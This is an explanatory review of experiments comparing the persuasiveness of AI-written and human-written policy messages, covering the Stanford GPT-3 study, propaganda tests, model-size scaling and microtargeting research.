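# GPT-3-written policy messages and how they persuade compared with human-written ones

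## How the Stanford experiments were run and what they found

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that writes new text in response to an instruction. LLMs can produce political arguments in any quantity at almost no cost, so researchers wanted to know whether these arguments persuade readers. In November and December 2022, a team based mainly at Stanford University tested this on 4,829 Americans. Short texts by GPT-3 and its successor GPT-3.5 arguing for a policy raised readers' support for it by about 2 to 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. For two of the policies, the team also collected arguments from ordinary people and found no difference in persuasiveness between those and the models' arguments.

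The team released a preprint in early 2023, before peer review. *Nature Communications* published the reviewed version, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel et al., 2025), in July 2025. It describes three preregistered experiments, meaning that the team publicly filed their questions and planned analysis before collecting the data. They report no departures from those plans. They did not predict whether people or machines would do better. Earlier experiments on political persuasion had mostly found small effects even for human authors, and earlier work on LLMs had tended to ask readers how persuasive a text seemed, which is an unreliable guide to whether it changes anyone's mind.

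### One design, three surveys

*10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, EGAP's methods guide for political scientists, defines a survey experiment as an experiment inside a survey. Each respondent gets a version at random, so differences between the groups' answers reflect the difference in versions plus random noise. In the Stanford surveys, each participant rated a policy, read a single fixed message with no chance to reply, and rated the policy again. The control group read a neutral text on an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing. Any change caused by answering the same questions twice also appears in the control group, so the effect of an argument is the change beyond the control group's.

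The rating was an average of five questions, each answered from 0 to 100. Bai and colleagues then estimated the effects with a regression of this form:

support after = a + b₁(AI) + b₂(human) + b₃(chosen) + c(support before) + error

Each bracketed label equals 1 for people who read that kind of message and 0 for everyone else. So b₁ is how many scale points the AI messages moved support, compared with the control group, among people who started with the same level of support.

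Asking about support beforehand makes the estimates much more precise, because most of the variation in people's answers comes from what they already thought. Political scientists long avoided this for fear of distorting the results. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested whether it does by rerunning six published experiments, with and without a prior question, on 13,163 Americans. The prior question made the measured effects slightly smaller and much more precise. If asking beforehand biases the Stanford results, it probably makes the measured effects slightly too small.

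The smallest of the surveys, with 1,203 participants, concerned a smoking ban. The researchers told GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) to try its best to write about 200 words that could persuade a reader to agree with the idea "We should enforce a total smoking ban in public places." They specified no audience, tone or facts to use. They collected 50 messages and showed each reader one at random, so the result reflects the average output rather than the effect of a single message.

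Fifty survey participants with no professional training in persuasion received the same instruction. They had to write at least 125 words, and they knew that the author of the most persuasive message would win $100. Another group of readers got AI messages that people had selected. To make the selection, 300 participants each looked at five randomly drawn GPT-3 texts and chose the one they thought most likely to succeed. Only people who already rated the ban at 60 or higher could write or choose messages.

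The survey on an assault weapons ban repeated this procedure with 2,016 participants, including nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The messages were longer, about 250 words, and came from GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003).

The last survey had 1,610 participants, whom the researchers recruited to match the US population in gender, race and age. Each read about one of four policies: a carbon tax, a child tax credit, paid parental leave or automatic voter registration. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to generate 15 messages for each policy and compared them only with a neutral text, not with human-written arguments. The evidence that GPT-3 and human authors are equally persuasive therefore comes only from the experiments on the smoking ban and the assault weapons ban. In *AI's Powers of Political Persuasion* (2023), an early news article about the preprint, Stanford's institute for human-centered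 AI (HAI) overlooked this limitation and reported that AI messages were at least as persuasive as human ones "across all topics".

### The size of the effects

The table shows each group's gain in support over the control group, in scale points. Square brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data.

| Policy and model | Participants | AI message | Lay writer's message | AI message chosen by a person |
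|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban (GPT-3) | 1,203 | 3.62 [1.92, 5.32] | 3.36 [1.67, 5.05] | 5.04 [3.26, 6.82] |
| Assault weapons ban (GPT-3.5) | 2,016 | 1.81 [0.69, 2.93] | 2.35 [1.23, 3.47] | 2.35 [1.23, 3.46] |
| Carbon tax, child tax credit, parental leave, voter registration (GPT-3.5) | 1,610 | 3.15 [2.31, 3.99] | not tested | not tested |

No interval in the table includes zero, so the messages probably had some effect. But the figure of 3.15 is an average over four policies, and support may not have risen for each one. Stanford HAI's list of policies on which readers became significantly more supportive does not include automatic voter registration.

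These shifts are small. A gain of three scale points could come from nearly everyone shifting a little or from a few people shifting a lot, and many of those who move will stay on the side where they began, so it does not mean that three people in a hundred changed sides. Bai and colleagues agree that the effects are small but reply that persuasion experiments with human authors usually find effects of this size. That is true, and it is the proper standard, because one short text on a familiar issue seldom does more. Willer, who directed the research, told Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, that shifts like these would not by themselves "destabilize society". Whether they matter outside a survey is disputed separately.

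Having a person choose among five AI texts may have helped. The chosen messages did 1.45 points better than the unselected ones in the smoking survey [-0.43, 3.34], 0.52 points better in the weapons survey [-0.70, 1.74], and 0.94 points better in the two combined [-0.01, 1.88]. The combined result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. If real, this would be an easy improvement, but Bai and colleagues also point to research in which laypeople were poor at predicting which political appeals persuade, and the question needs a larger test.

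### Whether GPT-3 persuaded "as well as" people

On the smoking ban, AI messages moved readers 0.26 points more than the lay writers' messages [-1.60, 2.12]. On the assault weapons ban, AI messages moved readers 0.52 points less [-1.74, 0.70]. Both intervals include zero, and Bai and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of message were similarly effective.

The conclusion is reasonable, but it goes further than the statistics support. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call inferring "no difference" from a non-significant result one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. Such a result can occur because two things are equal, or because the sample was too small, or the answers too variable, to reveal a difference that exists. The Stanford samples were large enough to detect an argument's effect against a neutral text,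 which is easier than detecting a difference between two arguments. With 1,203 participants, the smoking survey had a 95% chance of detecting an effect of 2.85 points, and the weapons survey had the same chance of detecting one of 1.87 points. Differences of those sizes between AI and human messages would have been nearly as large as the messages' own effects.

The lay writers' messages on the assault weapons ban had an effect of 2.35 points. At one end of the interval, GPT-3.5's messages would fall 1.74 points short of that, leaving them with only about a quarter of the human effect. At the other end, their effect would be nearly a third larger than the human one. For the smoking ban, the range runs from about half the human effect to over one and a half times as much. Neither survey alone can establish that the AI and human messages were nearly equally persuasive.

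Combining the two surveys gives a somewhat more precise estimate. A rough calculation, which is not in the published article, weights each survey's difference by its precision, so the weapons survey counts for more than twice as much as the smoking survey. The combined difference is about -0.3 points, with a 95% interval of about [-1.3, 0.7]. Large differences in either direction are therefore unlikely, at least for these two issues taken together, but a modest human advantage of up to half the lay writers' average effect remains possible.

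To show that two things are equal for practical purposes, a researcher has to state beforehand the range of differences too small to matter. Tomek and colleagues recommend testing two hypotheses, that the true difference lies above the range's upper limit and that it lies below the lower limit. If the data contradict both, the two things count as equivalent. This amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits entirely inside the limits. For the combined Stanford figures, that interval is roughly [-1.1, 0.6], which fits inside limits of 1.5 points either way but not inside limits of 1 point. The analysis plans that Bai and colleagues describe set no such limits, and choosing them now, after seeing the results, would prove little.

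Bai and colleagues also report Bayes factors. An ordinary significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no difference, but not for it. A Bayes factor can do either, because it compares how probable the data are if the difference is exactly zero with how probable they are if it is not. The factors were 24.57 for the smoking ban and 22.74 for the weapons ban, both in favour of zero difference. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, reports a convention that treats 3 as moderate evidence and 10 as strong.

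These large Bayes factors depend heavily on how the analyst defines the alternative to zero difference. The analyst must specify which differences seemed plausible before seeing the data, and how much weight each gets (the prior). Halsey gives a simplified example in which the observed difference is 0.2 units. The data favour zero over a difference of 1 unit by only 1.35 to 1, but over a difference of 2.3 units by 11 to 1, because the larger difference fits the same data less well. Similarly, a prior that gives much weight to large gaps between AI and human authors makes a small observed gap look like strong evidence of no gap. The main text of the article does not state the prior. It also reports a puzzling jump in the factors, from 48 for readers' ratings of the policies as "smart" to far above 10,000 for "compassionate" and "ethical", although the differences are just as close to zero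 and the intervals are wider. The Bayes factors are evidence of similarity, but the confidence intervals are a safer guide to how similar the AI and human results are.

The human-written messages came from amateurs, survey participants writing for a chance at $100. Bai and colleagues say that political consultants or professional campaigners might have written more persuasive messages than GPT-3. The AI texts were also nearly a fifth longer on average, on both issues. A later meta-analysis by Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, pooled these two comparisons with ten others and also found no significant overall difference.

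### Who moved

Bai and colleagues combined the smoking and weapons surveys to see which readers responded most. These analyses were exploratory, meaning that they had not chosen particular patterns to test in advance. The messages had more effect on stronger Democrats. The estimated effect of an AI message was 5.16 points [2.16, 8.16] smaller for the strongest Republicans than for the strongest Democrats. This difference is larger than the average effect, so the estimated effect on the strongest Republicans was little or nothing. For the lay writers' messages, the difference was similar, at 3.93 points [0.90, 6.95].

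Democrats may have moved more because they are easier to persuade, or because people move more readily towards positions their own side already holds. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because both messages argued for bans that are more popular on the American left and nobody read an argument for looser gun laws.

The AI messages had a larger effect on readers who already supported the policy more. The effect grew by about 0.05 points for every point of initial support, so someone who started at 80 would gain about 2.5 points more than someone who started at 30. For the lay writers' messages, that figure was zero. Willer suggested to Walsh that AI messages could increase polarization if they mainly strengthen existing views. This is worth testing, but the evidence for it comes from an unplanned analysis of two issues.

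The smoking and weapons surveys also excluded everyone who already rated the ban above 95, because such people had almost no room to rise. The average gain across the whole public would presumably be lower than the gains in those surveys. The survey on the four other policies had no such rule, and support still rose by 3.15 points, so the exclusion cannot explain the whole effect.

### What readers noticed

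The researchers did not tell participants who had written their message, so the results don't show how people respond to messages labeled as AI-written. In the weapons survey, they asked participants to guess the author, offering choices such as an adult, an expert, an intelligent adolescent and an AI program. Among those who had read an AI text, 94.4% chose something other than the AI program, compared with 94.7% of those who had read a human text. The survey took place in December 2022, only days or weeks after ChatGPT's release, and readers might guess differently today.

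Readers rated the unnamed writers of the AI messages as better informed than the human writers (by 3.6 points out of 100), more logical (3.5 points) and less angry (7.3 points). They also rated them as less inclined to tell stories, by 9.4 points, the largest gap. They rated them as less unique too, though this result weakened once Bai and colleagues corrected for the number of traits they had compared. Ratings of warmth, morality, creativity and authenticity did not differ significantly.

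A computer analysis that counted words in various categories is consistent with much of this. The AI messages averaged 237 words, compared with 200 for the human ones, and had more long words and a reading level about one school grade higher. The sharpest contrast was in "I", "me" and similar words, which made up 0.66% of the words in the human messages and 0.01% in the AI messages, which used "we" instead. The human messages used "they" more often and had more than twice as many negations. Overall emotional tone did not differ significantly. The analysis also scored the human texts as far more authentic in style, but readers' ratings of the authors showed no significant difference in authenticity.

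The two kinds of message may have persuaded in different ways, GPT-3's through facts and calm reasoning and the lay writers' through a personal voice. Bai and colleagues examined this with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, here the reader's impression of the author. The estimated effects were small and in the expected directions. The impression that the author used facts and evidence favoured GPT-3 by about 0.4 points, and the impression of a unique author favoured the lay writers by about 0.6. Bai and colleagues rightly advise caution, because the messages were randomly assigned but readers' impressions were not. Someone already persuaded by a message may call its author well informed for that reason, and the analysis cannot distinguish this from the impression causing the persuasion.

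### Answers given to please, and effects that might fade

People who have just read an argument for a gun ban can guess that the researchers hope they will support one, and may report more support for that reason, while people who read about skiing have no such clue. These demand effects could in principle produce a gap between the two groups even if nobody changed their mind. They probably don't explain why AI and human messages had similar effects, since both gave the same clue, but they might inflate the effects of both.

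Bai and colleagues consider this unlikely, citing *Demand effects in survey experiments* by Mummolo and Peterson (2019), who replicated five experimental designs with over 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected. Knowing the hypothesis did not change the results. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, with participants recruited from Prolific, which also supplied most of the Stanford participants. One of their experiments measured the change in people's feelings towards a group on a 100-point scale. Participants who had learned that the researchers expected a rise differed from the rest by -0.11 points [-1.02, 0.80]. The upper end of that interval is well below all three effects of AI messages in the table, although attitudes to a group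 are not quite the same as support for a policy. Openly asking participants to do the researchers a favour has changed behaviour in some earlier studies, but the Stanford procedure included no such request. Demand effects might account for a fraction of a point, but probably not for the whole effect.

Participants gave their second rating immediately after reading, and the researchers did not survey them again, so the experiments don't show how long the effects lasted. Some of the gain may have vanished within hours.

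In November 2023, the team gave GPT-4 the smoking-ban instruction and found its messages linguistically much like GPT-3's. They inferred that the effects would likely persist, but similar wording is only indirect evidence of similar persuasiveness. They did not repeat the experiment with a newer model before publication, so they never measured readers' opinions before and after a GPT-4 message.

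## GPT-3 and later models against other human writers

The Stanford experiments compared early models with amateurs. Other researchers have since tested newer models and stronger human writers, still using single messages. The models have usually come close to the human writers and have sometimes beaten them. But some of these comparisons did not measure whether opinions changed, and in others the humans worked at a disadvantage.

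### Vaccination messages from a health agency

*Working with AI to persuade* (Karinshak, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3's messages in favour of COVID-19 vaccination with those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The study first tested how often GPT-3 could write a usable message. Given a simple prompt, it produced 4 in 30 attempts. When the prompt included two examples, 16 of 52 messages were accurate, relevant and persuasive in intent without editing. GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, before the pandemic, and some of its messages were about flu or rubella.

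The team picked ten of the usable messages to represent GPT-3's best work, and took ten CDC messages from the agency's communication toolkit and social media posts. Each of 852 participants read one message, with no author named, and rated it. GPT-3's messages were rated more effective and better argued, and their readers reported more favourable attitudes to vaccination, although the researchers had predicted that the CDC's messages would do better. The gaps were widest among unvaccinated people, who rated the arguments at 3.05 out of 5 for GPT-3 and 2.76 for the CDC. Among vaccinated people, the ratings were 4.17 and 4.07. GPT-3's messages also did better in a second survey, among readers who saw no author label.

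The study compared GPT-3's best messages with the CDC's ordinary ones, because the team did not similarly select the CDC's messages for quality. It also did not measure attitude change, since nobody reported their attitude before reading and there was no control group that read nothing. Because messages were assigned at random, the difference in attitudes is some evidence that GPT-3's messages worked better. But the ratings would look the same whether both kinds of message persuaded readers a little or one kind put them off.

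### Articles by foreign propagandists

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3's articles with human-written ones from real political campaigns. They took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert operations, probably Iranian or Russian, and had GPT-3 write three articles on the topic of each. They then summarized each original in one sentence, such as "Saudi Arabia committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall". Several of these claims were false or debatable.

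In December 2021, 8,221 American adults rated their agreement with four of the claims without reading about them. They then read articles on the other two topics and rated those claims. Without an article, 24.4% agreed, compared with 47.4% after reading the original propaganda and 43.5% after reading GPT-3's articles.

Agreement was 3.9 percentage points lower for GPT-3's articles than for the human-written originals, mainly because a few of GPT-3's eighteen articles were weak, including two that never made the intended claim. When a person either discarded the articles that missed the point or improved the instructions given to GPT-3, agreement reached about 46%, which was not significantly different from the figure for the originals.

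Goldstein and colleagues also report that GPT-3 could outdo the propagandists, with 52.7% agreement, if someone improved the instructions and then used only the best of the three articles on each topic. That figure is probably too high, because the "best" article was the one that scored highest in the same survey. Even if three articles were equally persuasive, one would score highest by chance, and selecting it would inflate the result. The original propaganda had only one article per topic, so its score was not inflated in this way. Researchers could make the comparison fair by choosing the best articles in one survey and measuring their effect in another. In the Stanford experiments, people chose messages without seeing any results, and the gain was small and uncertain.

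The two experiments measured different things, so the effects of reading either kind of article, which look much larger than Stanford's 2 to 4 scale points, are not directly comparable with them. Most Americans already have a view on gun control, but few know whether Saudi Arabia offered to pay for a border wall, and a reader who has just seen an article saying so has little reason to doubt it. Agreement may partly show that the reader understood the article. The percentage who agree also exaggerates small changes, because it counts in full a person who moves from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree", a step of 25 points on a five-step scale running from 0 to 100. If 19 readers in 100 moved this far and nobody else moved, the percentage would rise by 19 points but the average by only about 5.

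The propagandists were not very strong opponents either. Their articles contained typos and grammatical errors, and only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy.

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, its operators copied stories from other sites almost word for word. They then began using GPT-3 to rewrite stories with a political slant. This became apparent when parts of the model's instructions appeared in published articles. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the site's busier period before the switch.

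The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the site switched to AI and ten published after. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' claims. The older articles did slightly better, but not significantly, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. The comparison does not isolate the effect of AI authorship, because the operators also changed many of their sources and the AI was rewriting existing stories. But it suggests that a working propaganda operation could use AI to publish far more articles without making each one much less persuasive.

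### Political consultants

Bai and colleagues had suggested that professional campaigners might write better messages than GPT-3. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested such professionals against GPT-4, using data from late 2023. Eight political consultants wrote 18 messages of under 200 words, three on each side of three issues. The 4,955 participants, about half of them Republicans and half Democrats, read messages by the consultants, messages by GPT-4, or nothing.

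With a plain instruction to write a persuasive argument, GPT-4 moved readers further than the consultants did, by 3.01 points out of 100 when arguing for a position and by 2.35 when arguing against it. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison. The overall lead also hides a sharp split, shown here as GPT-4's lead over the consultants in points:

| Issue | Left-leaning message | Right-leaning message |
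|---|---|---|
| US elections | not rigged: 0.86 | rigged: 4.14 |
| Deporting illegal immigrants | against: -0.07 | for: 3.39 |
| Vaccine mandates | for: 1.49 | against: 6.27 |

None of the differences for left-leaning messages is statistically significant. All three differences for right-leaning messages are significant, though the one on deportation is no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

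All eight consultants were Democrats, so they may have been worse at writing right-leaning messages, and Republican consultants might have done better. The consultants did not obviously put less effort into the right-leaning messages, which were about as long as their left-leaning ones. The left-leaning messages are a fairer test of the humans, and on those GPT-4 and the consultants were about equally persuasive.

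Even that may understate what professionals can do. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that consultants often work in groups, may spend weeks on a message, and may be more used to writing slogans and speeches than a paragraph of argument. Testing the 18 messages on thousands of readers can measure fairly precisely how well those messages worked, but eight consultants are too small a sample to show how well the profession writes in general.

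Readers had grown more suspicious since the Stanford surveys, in which about 5% guessed that an AI had written their message, but they were no better at spotting AI. In this experiment, more than 22% of those who read GPT-4's messages suspected an AI author, as did 25% of those who read only human messages.

### Newer and larger models

Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness* (April 2024) was an early comparison across model generations. It tested five of the company's own Claude models, from Claude 1.3 to Claude 3 Opus, on 56 claims about less familiar issues such as the ethics of space exploration. Lay writers competing for a bonus wrote the human arguments, as in the Stanford experiments. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument of about 250 words. Among both the small and the large models, each new generation was more persuasive than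 the last. The human arguments were still the most persuasive on average, but not significantly more so than those by Claude 3 Opus.

Three generations of models from one company cannot show whether the improvement would continue or what caused it. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) examined one possible cause, model size, which is measured by the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). They tested 22 open models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, all of which they had trained in the same way to follow instructions. They also tested GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are secret, and assumed that each had 300 billion parameters.

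Each of the 24 models wrote three messages on each of ten US policy positions, making 720 in all. In spring 2024, 25,982 American adults took part, and those in the AI group read one message each. A model of average size moved readers by 5.77 points [4.07, 7.48] compared with a control group that read nothing. Larger models did better, and the fitted curve gives the gain from a larger model as:

gain in points = 1.26 × ln(new size ÷ old size)

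Here ln is the natural logarithm, so the gain depends on the ratio between the models' sizes. Doubling a model's size adds about 0.9 points. A tenfold increase, such as from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters or from 70 billion to 700 billion, adds about 2.9. Adding 7 billion parameters to a 70-billion-parameter model brings only about 0.1 points.

A logarithmic curve flattens but never stops rising, so it does not by itself imply a limit. The preprint of *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) still described an "imminent ceiling". The published version says more cautiously that single messages "may soon reach" one, and it adds some evidence. An S-shaped curve, which does level off, fits the data somewhat better. It predicts that a model with 3 trillion parameters would beat one with 300 billion by less than a point, compared with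 2.9 points under the logarithmic formula. Direct comparisons also suggest levelling off. Neither GPT-4 Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, although the logarithmic formula predicts a gap of nearly 5 points.

A ceiling is plausible but unproven. The researchers chose the S-shaped curve after seeing the data, and it fits only slightly better than a power law, which would allow future models to gain perhaps 5 points.

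The study attributes the larger models' advantage to how well they completed the basic task. The researchers gave each message up to three points, one each for readable English, staying on topic and arguing for the right side. Models that averaged two points or fewer did not persuade at all. Once the analysis controlled for this score, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness. Message length, reading level, and moral or emotional language did not predict it either. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect scores, so they could not become more persuasive by improving on this measure.

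The researchers did not assign these scores at random, so something else that improves with model size could be responsible. But the explanation fits the earlier experiments. GPT-3's messages about COVID-19 vaccines were often off topic, and its propaganda was nearly as persuasive as the foreign propagandists' once a person removed the articles that didn't make the intended point. Once a model reliably writes a coherent argument for the assigned side, a 200-word message may not get much more persuasive.

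No model in the study was significantly more persuasive than the human benchmark. The benchmark was a set of ten messages written by researchers, one per issue, that had proved persuasive in an earlier experiment. These messages were a tougher comparison than ones written by survey participants, but ten are too few to detect a modest difference in either direction.

Models differ in training as well as size, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not train theirs to persuade. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) suggests that such training can matter. Texts from a model with extra training on persuasive material changed attitudes 73% more than texts from a comparison model without it. In the same experiment, GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did, so even a capable model does not always persuade.

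No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the Stanford comparison of single human and AI messages using a current model. The nearest evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which British adults read 200-word messages by GPT-4o or the later GPT-4.5. The published figures imply that both models moved readers by about 7 points, which is consistent with persuasiveness levelling off, but the experiment included no human writers. Recent studies comparing AI with people, such as *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), tested live conversation, which is a different skill from writing a single message.

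### What the pooled comparisons show

The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, published in December 2025, combines 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from 7 studies with 17,422 participants. Because the studies used different scales, it converts each result into Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between the AI and human averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary, with a slight correction for small samples. The pooled result was g = 0.02 [-0.048, 0.093], a tiny, non-significant lead for AI.

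If answers on a 101-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, the estimate would correspond to a lead of half a point for AI, with an interval from 1.2 points in favour of people to 2.3 points in favour of AI. That rules out a large average difference, but a single message often moves readers by only 2 to 4 points, so a gap of 2 points would matter.

Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76% of the variation between the results reflects true differences between the studies, and the rest reflects chance. AI was clearly ahead in some settings and behind in others, so the near-tie on average is not a good reason to expect a tie in a new campaign or experiment.

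The meta-analysis is also not independent support for the earlier findings, because it includes the Stanford comparisons, the propaganda experiment, and the two surveys of vaccination messages, which contributed ratings of hand-picked texts. Only seven of its twelve comparisons involved single messages, and the other five involved conversations. It does not include the experiment with political consultants.

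To explain the variation, Hölbling and colleagues looked at the language model, the subject and whether the exchange was interactive. None of these made a significant difference on its own. When they put all three into one statistical model, it accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, and every factor became significant. That model estimates six numbers from twelve results, and they warn that it may be overfitting, meaning that it fits chance patterns in a small dataset.

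The combined analysis also has little basis for separating the effect of a model from that of its setting, because the two overlap. All the GPT-3 results come from single messages and all the Claude results from conversations. GPT-4 appears in both formats, but its single messages were all about health and its conversations all about politics. The analysis finds that GPT-3 persuades better relative to people than GPT-4 does. Given the list of studies, that finding depends entirely on comparing GPT-3's ten hand-picked vaccination messages, which were tested against the CDC's, with GPT-4's health stories, which were tested against different human texts.

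## Tailoring messages to readers and labelling them as AI-written

The same model's message may persuade more if it is tailored to the reader, or less if the reader knows that an AI wrote it. Campaigns hope that tailoring will make their messages more persuasive, and some lawmakers have counted on disclosure to make AI-written messages less so.

### Writing for one reader

Tailoring means writing a message to fit a reader's traits, such as age, party or personality. Political campaigns call it microtargeting. Human writers can usually produce only a few versions, each for a large group, but an LLM can write a new one for every reader in seconds.

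*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested tailored messages from GPT-4 on 8,587 Americans. Participants reported ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. The survey software put between one and nine of these into a prompt asking GPT-4 for about 200 words that would persuade a person with those attributes to take a certain position. GPT-4 was also told to suit its arguments, tone and style to the person without mentioning the details or revealing that it was an AI. Participants read the message and rated their support for the position.

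To find out what tailoring adds, researchers need to compare tailored messages with two other kinds. A generic message, which the same model writes without personal details, shows whether tailoring persuades people more than an ordinary good argument does. A message tailored to somebody else shows whether the fit with the reader matters. Hackenburg and Margetts used both, along with a control group that read nothing. The table shows the gains in support over the control group, in points out of 100.

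| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to somebody else | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly but not significantly worse than the generic ones. The difference was about -1.4 points [-3.6, 0.8], based on a rough calculation from the published significance test, so this kind of tailoring is unlikely to have a large average benefit. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader did not help significantly either.

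Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best argument for a policy may be much the same for everyone. GPT-4 may be wrong about what people in a given group believe. Or it may be accurate about the group's average view but write as if every member held it, producing stereotyped messages that put readers off.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from tailoring. They ran two experiments with Americans, one about immigration (1,862 participants) and one about politics in school classrooms (1,819 participants). GPT-4 argued against people's existing views, using a generic message, a tailored message or a six-turn conversation. In the conversations, it either argued directly, with access to the participant's details, or used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that helps people find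 their own reasons to change.

Nearly every approach shifted people's views by about 2.5 to 4 points out of 100, except motivational interviewing on immigration, which had no significant effect. The researchers had predicted that tailored messages would persuade people more than generic ones, and that conversations would persuade them more than either. The experiments could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points between approaches, so any benefit from tailoring was probably small.

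Argyle and colleagues had a model summarize the main argument of each text, and the summaries were similar across all four approaches, so GPT-4 had apparently changed the presentation more than the argument. Tailoring might work better if a model chose a different argument for each reader, but these experiments can't show that.

### Where tailoring seemed to work

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable results for tailoring. In seven small experiments with 1,788 participants in total, GPT-3 and ChatGPT wrote advertisements and political appeals for people with particular personalities or moral values. For example, an iPhone advertisement might address someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". Of 33 tests of whether people responded better to messages that matched their traits, 30 had results in the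 expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

Most of these tests measured how persuasive people found a message. Effects on how much people said they would pay or donate were weaker. In a preregistered experiment with 320 participants, who each saw only one message per topic, matching messages to readers improved the ratings but did not significantly change the amounts.

Only the last of the seven experiments compared tailored advertisements with generic ones. Its 297 participants rated a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale, and said they would spend $117 more on the trip. For Nike sneakers, neither difference was significant.

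Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested tailoring in live debates. They matched 900 Americans at random with either GPT-4 or another participant for a ten-minute written debate, and told each person which side to argue. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and party. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

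The main result is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. After a debate with GPT-4 that had personal details, the odds of ending up closer to the opponent's view were 81.2% higher [26.0%, 160.7%] than after a debate with a person who had none. This does not mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81% more people. Suppose that 40% of those who debated a person ended up on the opponent's side of the scale. The corresponding figure for GPT-4 would be:

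odds against a person = 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67

odds against GPT-4 = 0.67 × 1.812 = 1.21

probability against GPT-4 = 1.21 ÷ (1 + 1.21) = 0.55

An odds ratio of 1.812 would raise a 40% chance to about 55%. Salvi and colleagues also convert the ratio directly to a probability: 1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 0.644. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time. Two equally good persuaders would each score 50%.

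That figure compares an AI that had personal details with a person who didn't, so it does not measure the effect of tailoring. Measuring that effect requires comparing GPT-4 with the details to GPT-4 without them. The original article reported this difference as significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found a calculation error, described in *Author Correction*. After the correction, the details raised the odds by 48.7% [-2.9%, 127.6%], which is not significant. By the same conversion, GPT-4 with the details would beat GPT-4 without them about 60% of the time [49%, 69%]. Each version debated only about 150 people, so the results are compatible with a large benefit from tailoring or with none.

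### Why the studies disagree

One reason is the choice of comparison message. In Hackenburg and Margetts's results on NATO, messages tailored to the reader gained 5.62 points, messages tailored to somebody else gained 0.96, and the generic message gained 8.37. A researcher who tested only the two kinds of tailored message would conclude that tailoring works very well. Most of the tests by Matz and colleagues compared better-matched messages with worse-matched ones, so they may partly show the harm done by a bad match, as Matz and colleagues acknowledge.

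What a study measures also matters, because ratings of persuasiveness are an unreliable guide to attitude change. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) also used ratings, finding that people rated real political advertisements as more persuasive when the wording suited their personality. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) used real money, though only ten cents per person. Participants read appeals by GPT-4.5 and by people, then could keep the money or give it to charities. They report a gain from tailoring in one of their two experiments and a penalty for tailoring to the wrong reader in the other.

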